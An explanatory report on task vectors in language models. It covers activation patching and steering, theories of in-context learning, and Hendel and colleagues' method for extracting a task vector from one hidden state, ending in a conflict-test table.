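# Using task vectors to study what language models learn from examples in the prompt

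## In-context learning, hidden states and task vectors

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task after seeing examples of it in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a capable model continues the text "hot → cold, up → down, big →" with "small", although no instruction mentions opposites. Each complete pair of input and output is called a demonstration, and the final input, "big", is the query, for which the model must supply the output.

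In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) and, independently, Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*) found that a single vector can often replace the examples in a prompt. The vector is a list of numbers taken from inside a model as it processes examples of a task, and it often makes the same model do that task when the prompt has no examples. Researchers have since used these task vectors to study what a model learns from its examples.

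In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets, varying only the prompt and keeping the weights fixed. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Larger models often gained more from demonstrations than smaller ones.

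In machine learning, "learning" usually means adjusting a model's weights to reduce its error on training data, and the adjusted weights hold whatever the model has learned. A language model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, yet its predictions improve. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) described the mechanisms behind this improvement as still largely unknown.

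Given the prompt "hot → chaud, small → petit, big →", the model should answer "grand" where it answered "small" before. The weights and the query are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes afresh for each prompt. A task vector is a selection from those numbers.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each hidden state consists of 12,288 numbers, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 1,920 hidden states. GPT-J, a smaller open model used in much of the research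 on task vectors, has 28 layers.

The model predicts the next word from the last token's final hidden state. An output layer converts this vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In the example, the last token is the arrow after "big". Its starting vector contains no information about size or opposites, but by the final layer its hidden state has to make "small" the likely next word.

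Two sorts of component bring this about. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Todd and colleagues write the update at the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward network. In words, the new hidden state equals the old hidden state plus the head outputs plus the feed-forward output.

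A hidden state is therefore a running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream, and much of the literature uses that name. The paper describes two properties that matter for task vectors. First, the heads in a layer contribute independently, so a researcher can take the output of a few heads without the others. Second, information stays in the sum unless a later component removes it, so a vector inserted at layer 9 can still have an effect at layer 20.

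To update the last token's hidden state, a head first computes a "value" vector from the hidden state of each token up to and including the last. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, multiplies the average by a matrix of its own, and adds the result to the last token's hidden state. A head that puts most of its weight on "cold" and "down" therefore adds a vector computed mostly from those two words to the arrow's hidden state.

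The feed-forward network handles one token at a time, so any information about the demonstrations that affects the answer has to reach the arrow through attention heads. The heads could bring over a compact description of the task, or they could bring over pieces of individual demonstrations, layer after layer, for comparison with the query. In the second case, no single vector would be a good substitute for the examples. The architecture allows both, so only experiments can show which one a trained model uses.

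### Few-shot, zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts

Those experiments compare the model's behaviour on three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Example | What it offers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | hot → cold, up → down, big → | The format, the kind of words involved, and the mapping from input to output |
| Zero-shot | big → | The query alone |
| Shuffled-label | hot → down, up → cold, big → | The format and the kind of words, with no consistent mapping |

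Brown and colleagues' zero-shot prompts include an instruction in plain language, such as a request to translate. In work on task vectors, a zero-shot prompt usually contains only the query, and that is what the term means in the rest of this report.

Models do badly on zero-shot prompts such as "big →" because the prompt does not specify a task. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on six tasks, including antonyms, country capitals and English-to-French translation. They kept only queries that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations. On zero-shot prompts, it gave the expected answer 5.5% of the time.

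The figure was 39.1% on shuffled-label prompts, which is high given that the examples in them are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels barely reduce accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Their explanation was that demonstrations with wrong labels still show the set of possible outputs, the kind of input text, and the format. A shuffled list of countries and capitals still pairs countries with capitals, so a model can use it to make a good guess at what should follow "France →".

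The shuffled-label prompt is a useful control because it has the same words and layout as the few-shot prompt and differs only in how inputs are paired with labels. A difference in accuracy between the two therefore comes from the pairing, whereas a difference between few-shot and zero-shot prompts could also come from the format, vocabulary or length of the text.

### Replacing an activation and adding to one

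Researchers insert vectors into a model in two ways. Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
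3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the replaced activation matters for producing that answer. In studies of in-context learning, the stored activation comes from a run on a few-shot prompt and replaces the corresponding activation in a run on a zero-shot or shuffled-label prompt.

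The direction of the transfer affects what the experiment tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Moving an activation from a few-shot run into a zero-shot run tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation that was replaced. Neither result implies the other. For example, if a model has two separate routes to the same answer, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

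Steering adds a vector to a hidden state without replacing it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took the activations for the prompt "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", multiplied the difference by a chosen coefficient, and added the result while the model continued "I hate you because". Adding the vector changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love, with no change to the model's weights.

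Suppose that hidden states had only three numbers, that the arrow's hidden state in a zero-shot run was (2, −1, 0), and that the vector to insert was (0, 3, 1). Patching would replace the arrow's hidden state with (0, 3, 1), while steering would add the two vectors to give (2, 2, 1).

Patching wipes out whatever the model had computed at that token. Heads in later layers can still draw on the separate hidden states of the word "big", which limits the damage. Steering preserves the earlier computation, but the experimenter must choose how strongly to add the vector. Adding twice the vector would give (2, 5, 2), and the method doesn't specify the right multiple in advance. Turner and colleagues tuned both the coefficient and the layer. When steering fails, the vector may lack the information, or the experimenter may have added it at the wrong strength or in the wrong place. Hendel and colleagues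 patched in their task vectors, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs, so their results are not directly comparable.

### The recovered share

An accuracy of 70% with a task vector could be a triumph or a failure, depending on how the model does without the vector and how it does with real examples. The recovered share takes both into account:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{few-shot accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

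In an invented example, a model's accuracy is 10% on zero-shot prompts, 90% on few-shot prompts, and 70% on zero-shot prompts with the vector inserted. The examples raise accuracy by 80 percentage points and the vector raises it by 60, so the recovered share is 60/80, or 75%. Zhang and Nanda normalise patching effects in the same way, with 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for full restoration. They apply the formula to the gap between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers. Unlike accuracy, this gap can register a shift too small to change the top answer.

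The recovered share means little when demonstrations barely help, because the denominator is close to zero. For example, a model at 88% without examples, 90% with them and 91% with the vector has a recovered share of 150%. The share also depends on the baseline. On the queries that Todd and colleagues kept, few-shot accuracy is 100% by construction. A hypothetical vector that brought GPT-J to 70% would recover 68% of the gap above the zero-shot baseline of 5.5%, but only 51% of the gap above the shuffled-label baseline of 39.1%. Even a high share does not show which queries the vector gets right. The vector could succeed on the easy ones and fail on those where the examples helped most.

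### Two meanings of "task vector"

The term is older than the research on in-context learning, and it first referred to weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained an existing model further on a task and subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pre-trained}}$$

They called the difference $\tau$ a task vector. Adding it to the original weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse, which is sometimes the aim. After fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, they subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

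Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name for vectors of activations and acknowledged in a footnote that they were overloading it. Both senses are still in use, and *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), for example, concerns differences between weights. The two kinds of vector have little in common beyond their purpose. A weight-space task vector for GPT-3 would have 175 billion entries, while one of the model's hidden states has 12,288. The weight-space vector would require additional training to obtain and would alter the model for every later prompt. A hidden state comes from running the model on a prompt and affects only the runs into which someone inserts it. From here on, "task vector" means a vector of activations, taken from few-shot prompts and meant to make the model do the task when inserted elsewhere.

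Hendel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that in-context learning compresses the demonstrations into a single task vector, which the rest of the network applies to the query. If this is right, the vector's few thousand numbers contain everything the model learned from its examples, and anyone who can interpret them can find out what that was.

If a vector can replace the examples in a prompt and still make a model produce opposites, there are several possible explanations of what the model learned from those examples. One is task recognition. The model saw many antonyms in training, and the vector may only select an ability it already had, much as the word "antonym" would. Another is task learning, in which the vector carries a new mapping. A vector would have to do this to work for a newly invented code that pairs "hot" with "lamp" and "up" with "river", because the model has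 no existing ability to select. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open which of the two occurs. A third possibility is that the vector mainly conveys the format and the kind of word to produce, as a prompt with shuffled labels does. A high recovered share on familiar tasks does not by itself show which explanation is correct.

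## Competing accounts of how examples change behaviour, and what each predicts

By the time the first task vectors were extracted in 2023, researchers had already proposed four accounts of how examples change a model's behaviour. The model might infer which familiar task the examples come from, run something like a training algorithm on them, copy patterns from earlier in the prompt, or pick up cues about the format and the possible answers. The accounts differ on whether a single vector could replace the examples, and on what that vector would contain.

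### Bayesian inference over tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the text that language models train on. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, while a recipe lists ingredients and then instructions. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the hidden pattern a document follows, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. The examples in a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" share a concept, even though the prompt is not a natural document. A model that infers the concept will follow "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

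If each concept corresponds to a task $c$, the probability of an answer $y$ to a query $x$ after demonstrations $S$ is

$$p(y \mid S, x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid S)$$

Each task the model knows gives its own answer to the query, and the formula weights these answers by how probable the demonstrations make each task. (The query is also some evidence about the task, which this version leaves out.)

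Suppose a model initially gives the task "antonym" a probability of 0.02, and each demonstration is 20 times more likely under that task than under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration then multiplies the odds of the antonym task by 20. Suppose also that the probability of answering "big" with "small" is 0.9 under the antonym task and 0.01 under the alternatives.

| Demonstrations | Probability of "antonym" | Probability of answering "small" |
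|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

In this formula the demonstrations affect the answer only through $p(c \mid S)$. If a model kept those probabilities in one hidden state, moving that state to another prompt should have the same effect as moving the demonstrations. The formula also implies that a task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero after any number of demonstrations.

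Xie and colleagues proved that a model of this kind approaches the best possible predictions as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof covers artificial text in which an unseen state determines each word. It requires that each demonstration carry more information about the task than is lost at the unnatural joins between demonstrations, and that the task occur in the training text. They then trained small models on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from one concept, and also when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. In one setting with 64 demonstrations, a four-layer transformer reached 60.2% accuracy, while an LSTM of similar size, an older kind of network without attention heads, reached 95.8%, so attention is not essential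 to the effect, at least on text this simple.

The main objection to the Bayesian account is that real language models violate the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Under this property, the learner's current prediction equals the average of its future predictions over the examples it expects to see next. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence of the violation, and hence an argument that language models' in-context learning is not Bayesian.

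One reply is that the violation rules out only exact inference. Xie and colleagues' theory assumes a model that fits its training text perfectly, and no real model does. A looser Bayesian account is harder to refute, and so is one extended to new tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers imitate a Bayesian predictor even on classes of function absent from training. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle an unseen concept by recombining familiar parts, such as a known operation with new subject matter. But the account rules out less as more of these combinations are counted as known tasks.

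### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer can do the equivalent in its activations while it reads a prompt, as if it were training a smaller model on the demonstrations.

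The cleanest case uses numbers in place of words. Each demonstration pairs an input vector $x_i$ with an output $y_i$, and the task is to find a matrix $W$ such that $Wx_i$ is close to $y_i$. The squared error over $N$ demonstrations is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

and the prediction for a query $x$ is therefore

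$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

An attention head computes a sum of the same form. It compares a "key" vector $k_i$ from each earlier token with a vector $q$ from the current token, and weights the value vectors $v_i$ by the results. Ordinary attention first rescales the weights so that they are positive and add up to one. Linear attention skips this step, so its output is $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q)$. Suppose each demonstration occupies a single token and the head's matrices select $v_i = y_i$, $k_i = x_i$ and $q = x$. The output is then $(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top)x$. The head's output matrix can supply the factor $\eta/N$, which makes the result identical to one gradient step.

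For example, with the demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3 and $\eta/N = 1$, the gradient step produces the weights (2, 3), which give 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 for the query (2, 1). The head gets the same answer without computing those weights. Its scores for the two demonstrations are 2 and 1, and it multiplies each score by that demonstration's output and adds the results to get 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

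Von Oswald and colleagues checked whether training leads to this solution. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten demonstrations each. On 10,000 fresh problems, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones did not increase the error, which is better evidence of a shared algorithm than matching outputs alone. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs. The agreement was looser with ordinary attention.

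Even for linear regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes that the algorithm is gradient descent. It argues that transformers learn a faster method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. The evidence for gradient descent is less direct in language models. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared prompting with fine-tuning on real datasets and found similarities on several measures, according to *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023).

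Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that most of this work shows what a transformer can do rather than what pretrained language models do. The regression models were trained only on sequences of demonstrations from the same type of task they were later tested on, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. The hand-built solution also needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and the share is far lower in LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

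Shen and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-7B support the same conclusion. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but reordering the demonstrations in a prompt changed the model's output. The prompted model was even more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. They also fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations they had used as prompts, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. Prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than did two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders.

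A defender can answer that the model might run gradient descent on some smaller internal model rather than on the weights that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned. They tried two plausible candidates for this internal model, found a similar gap, and acknowledged that they could not search all the others. This version of the hypothesis remains possible, but it will be difficult to test until someone specifies the internal model.

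Work from 2025 establishes something more general about prompts and weights. Dherin and colleagues proved that adding a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the block's feed-forward weights. Let $a$ be the output of the attention layer for the query alone, $a + \delta$ its output when the demonstrations are present, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. The change is

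$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\, a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

because $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$. This derivation leaves out the connection that carries the old hidden state past the feed-forward network. Including it adds a separate vector to the update, which Dherin and colleagues liken to the task vectors of Hendel and Todd.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama. In their tests on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights, the model with altered weights and no prompt had almost the same output probabilities as the original model with the prompt. They had to recompute the weight change for every generated token.

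These results are exact, but they lend little support to the idea that language models learn by gradient descent, because the identity also holds for prompts that contain no task and for networks with random, untrained weights. Dherin and colleagues also note that any series of additive updates can be rewritten as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error. It matters more for work on task vectors that $a$ and $\delta$ both depend on the query. The theorem therefore guarantees a weight change for each query, but not a single change that works for all of them.

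### Copying by induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each token's hidden state, so the hidden state at "Dursley" includes the information that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its probability.

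Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, provided that they can also match tokens that are similar rather than identical. They tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short early window, and more than 75% of the final level of in-context learning appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that induction heads could form in a single layer. Removing induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning in small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for newer models on synthetic sequences.

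Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the case is weaker for large models, where their evidence is mostly correlational and some other ability that forms at the same time could explain both the heads and the improvement. They also measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 500th and the 50th token of a text. This difference includes every benefit of a longer context, such as knowing the names of the characters, so it may be a poor measure of how well models learn tasks from demonstrations. Literal copying would not help with "big →" in the antonym prompt, because neither "big" nor "small" has occurred before.

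In reply, they point to heads that pass the strict test for copying but also do more abstract matching. One such head, in a model with 13 billion weights, helps translate between English, French and German. Another works on an invented classification task with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to supply the number, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These are only a few examples, but they make the broader hypothesis plausible.

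A head of this kind retrieves a different item for each query. If most in-context learning works this way, the model doesn't need to summarise the task, and a vector from one query should help little with another.

### Cues, task recognition and task learning

On the fourth account, demonstrations mostly provide cues about text, labels and format, and the mapping from inputs to labels comes from the model's training. The evidence is behavioural. In the experiments of *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, which cover 26 datasets and models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, random labels reduced accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Swapping the inputs for unrelated sentences reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and swapping the labels for random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Demonstrations that did not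 pair inputs with labels were little or no better than none. Performance also rose little beyond eight demonstrations.

Averages over datasets can hide exceptions, and Min and colleagues report a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a financial news dataset. Random labels are also a mild test. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the demonstrations don't consistently contradict what the model would predict without them.

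Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a harsher test by reversing the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They still scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% means that the model follows the demonstrations over its prior knowledge. Over six datasets with 16 demonstrations per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. If it had followed the reversed labels as accurately as the correct ones, it would have scored 9.7%. Smaller models stayed near or above chance. The cue account cannot explain the large model's result, because both prompts contain the same inputs, label set and format.

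Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately. They defined task recognition as depending on the inputs and the labels but not on which input goes with which label, and measured it with random labels. To measure task learning, they removed all instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, which they reassigned for each prompt. They tested three model families on 16 classification datasets.

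With random labels, even models with 350 million weights scored above chance, and accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Small models did poorly with arbitrary symbols, but accuracy rose steeply as models got larger and demonstrations were added. The largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-weight model from Meta matched their usual accuracy with only 16 demonstrations.

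Wei and colleagues had counted that same GPT-3 model among the "small" ones, because it fell to chance on reversed labels but not below. The two findings are compatible, because a model has to overcome the established meaning of a word like "negative" but not of an arbitrary symbol, which has none. Instruction tuning (further training to follow written instructions) widens the gap between arbitrary and reversed labels. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it made Google's PaLM models better at using labels such as "foo" and "bar", but the tuned models no longer went below chance on reversed labels.

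Neither test fully isolates the learning of a new mapping. A model that sorts reviews into "foo" and "bar" may recognise the familiar distinction between praise and criticism and learn only two new names. Pan and colleagues raise this possibility and call it an advanced form of task recognition. Wei and colleagues provide better evidence for task learning. They found that sufficiently large models can learn linear classification with arbitrary labels, where there is no familiar category to rename.

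Later tests mostly confirm that smaller models find it hard to override the meaning of a label:

- Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even with the largest number of demonstrations tested.
- *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight models on eight tasks. Eight correct demonstrations raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 69.5% to 79.3%. Reversed demonstrations lowered accuracy but never made the model adopt the reversed meanings.
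- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) is more positive. All its models, some with little more than a billion weights, improved at giving the reversed answers as they saw more demonstrations, on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

The last two results may differ less than they seem to, since a model can move towards the reversed labels without preferring them. Eight demonstrations may also be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that models need many more demonstrations to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona, and its Bayesian model predicts the behaviour closely. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) finds that task recognition and task learning compete while a model trains, so a model that is good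 at one is not necessarily good at the other.

Task-vector experiments need access to a model's internals, so they generally use open models of modest size. For these models, researchers should expect by default that a vector reflects task recognition.

### What each account predicts about a vector

More than one of these accounts can be true, because they describe different things. The Bayesian formula specifies which answer a model should give, gradient descent is a procedure for finding an answer, induction heads are parts of the network, and the cue account concerns which parts of the prompt supply the information. A model could approximate Bayesian inference by taking gradient steps that rely on copying. Von Oswald and colleagues found part of this combination in a small transformer whose inputs and outputs occupied separate tokens. Its first layer copied each output next to its input,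 and its second layer performed a gradient step. The results with random labels fit both the Bayesian account and the cue account, since Xie and colleagues showed that the inputs alone carry evidence about the task.

The accounts differ on whether the effect of the demonstrations can be separated from the query. In the regression example, the attention head's output was 7 for the query (2, 1), but it would be 5 for (1, 1), so transplanting the 7 would give the wrong answer. Only a representation of the weights (2, 3) would transfer, and the later layers would have to multiply it by the new query. This problem doesn't arise under the Bayesian and cue accounts, because a description of the task or the format is the same for every query. An experimenter can tell these two accounts apart by taking a second vector from prompts with shuffled labels. If the cue account is right, this vector should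 work about as well as the original.

Some of the predictions below require an extra assumption. In particular, Xie and colleagues' theory is about a model's output probabilities, and does not imply that a single hidden state encodes the probabilities of all the tasks.

| Account | Should one vector replace the examples? | Should it depend on the query? | Should it work for novel mappings? | What should more demonstrations do? |
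|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | Yes, if the model stores the task probabilities compactly | Only slightly | No, unless the mapping combines familiar parts | Make the vector settle quickly on one task |
| Gradient descent | Only if it encodes the learned weights and later layers can apply them | Yes, for the output of an attention layer | Yes | Keep refining it, with each demonstration adding a term |
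| Induction heads | No, since the heads retrieve something different for each query | Yes | Only for queries that resemble a demonstration | Improve the chance of a close match, without producing a stable vector |
| Cues about labels and format | Yes, for tasks the model already knows | No | No | Very little after the first few |

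## Extracting a task vector from one hidden state

A model that answers each query by comparing it with the individual demonstrations has no use for a summary of the task. Hendel and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that the model first works out a rule from the demonstrations and then applies the rule to the query. With $T$ for the transformer, $S$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the query, they write this as

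$$T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))$$

The left side is the model's ordinary output on the whole prompt. On the right, the learning step $A$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta = A(S)$ without using the query. The application step $f$ then computes the answer from only $\theta$ and the query.

The framework comes from statistical learning theory, in which a learner picks one function from a fixed set called the hypothesis class. A list of parameters identifies each function. In the earlier regression example, the class is all linear functions. The learning step finds the weights (2, 3), and the application step multiplies them by the query. For a language model, the class would be the set of functions the model can apply to a query, each obtained by setting one of its hidden states to some $\theta$.

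The equation could easily be false, because attention heads can read both the demonstrations and the query in every layer.

### The procedure

Hendel and colleagues assume that the first $L$ layers carry out the learning step at the prompt's final arrow and the remaining layers carry out the application step. In their example, the demonstrations are "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and the query is "Corn".

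1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a different query, such as "Plum →", and save the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and replace the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with the saved vector.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model's top prediction is "Yellow".
4. Repeat this for each possible $L$ on a development set, and use the best layer for the final test.

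"Plum" is a dummy query, used to keep the real query's answer out of the vector. If the prompt ended in "Corn →", the arrow's hidden state may already contain "yellow" by layer $L$, and patching it in would transfer that answer rather than the rule. The only answer a vector from the plum prompt could contain is "purple", so a correct answer for corn has to come from the later layers. Stopping the arrow from attending to any query is more direct, but it led to poor performance.

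The dummy query gives less protection against leaked answers on tasks with few possible answers. If the task is to name a location's continent, a vector made with "Paris" might contain "Europe", which is also correct for "Berlin". A researcher can check for this by using only dummies whose answers differ from the real query's answer, and counting how often the patched model gives the dummy's answer.

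Leaving the demonstrations out of the second run removes another confound. If they were present, heads after layer $L$ could attend to them directly, and the hidden states of "Corn" could contain information about them, because that word comes after them in the prompt. The arrow in the second run is only a placeholder, since the patch overwrites its hidden state and no earlier token can attend to it.

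All the tasks have single-token answers. Hendel and colleagues chose this for simplicity, but it also makes the results easier to interpret. With longer answers, a model could predict the later tokens from the first one. After "Buenos", for example, it can produce "Aires" without knowing that the task is to name capitals.

The results of the layer sweep are predictable at both ends. Before the first layer, the arrow has the same vector in both runs, so the patch changes nothing and accuracy stays at the zero-shot level. After the last layer, only the output layer remains, so the model gives the dummy's answer to every query. Any other result at these two points indicates a bug in the code. The three LLaMA models peaked at a similar intermediate layer, even though they have 32, 40 and 60 layers, and the curves for the other models were similar.

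The development set must be separate from the final test queries. With 50 queries and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the best-scoring of 32 layers will tend to look better than it is. Many later researchers choose a layer for each task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), for example, averages the hidden state over 100 prompts at whichever layer gives the highest accuracy on that task. Averaging dilutes whatever is specific to one dummy query.

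### How much accuracy the vector keeps

The experiments covered 18 tasks. Six were algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item in a list. The other twelve were split evenly among translation, linguistic tasks such as giving antonyms or past tenses, and tasks that required factual knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. The experiments used open models available in 2023: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights.

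Averaged over tasks, the patched models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy. Without the patch, accuracy on the same short, example-free prompt was only 10–20%, so the whole improvement comes from replacing one hidden state.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The recovered shares below follow from the accuracies that Hendel and colleagues report for each task.

| Model and task | No examples | Task vector | Examples | Recovered share |
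|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, average of 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% | 90% |
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-J, next letter | 16% | 100% | 86% | 120% |
| GPT-J, uppercase to lowercase | 0% | 46% | 100% | 46% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item in a list | 96% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% | 24% |

GPT-J did better on the next-letter task with the vector than with the examples, although under the equation the two outputs should be the same. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) argue in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that accuracy is therefore an indirect criterion. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers with the vector and with the examples, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On four classification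 datasets and two models, a smaller divergence went with higher accuracy. Their measure needs no correct labels, and it would also reveal a vector that gets as many answers right as the examples do but makes different mistakes.

If the vector represents the task, it should also stay similar when the demonstrations and dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task with LLaMA 7B, varying both, and plotted them with t-SNE, which draws vectors with many dimensions as points on a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster. The original vectors were also closer together within a task than between tasks, which is stronger evidence because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters. But prompts for different tasks also contain different kinds of words, so vectors that encoded only the vocabulary might cluster in the same way.

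### The conflict test

The accuracy comparison tests only whether the vector is sufficient. In an ordinary few-shot run, later layers can still attend to the demonstrations, so the model might not rely on such a vector. To test whether it does, Hendel and colleagues put demonstrations of task A back in the prompt and inserted a vector from demonstrations of task B at the arrow. The two tasks take the same inputs but require different outputs.

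| Task A, in the prompt | Task B, in the vector | Accuracy on A, no vector inserted | Accuracy on B, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Lowercase to uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

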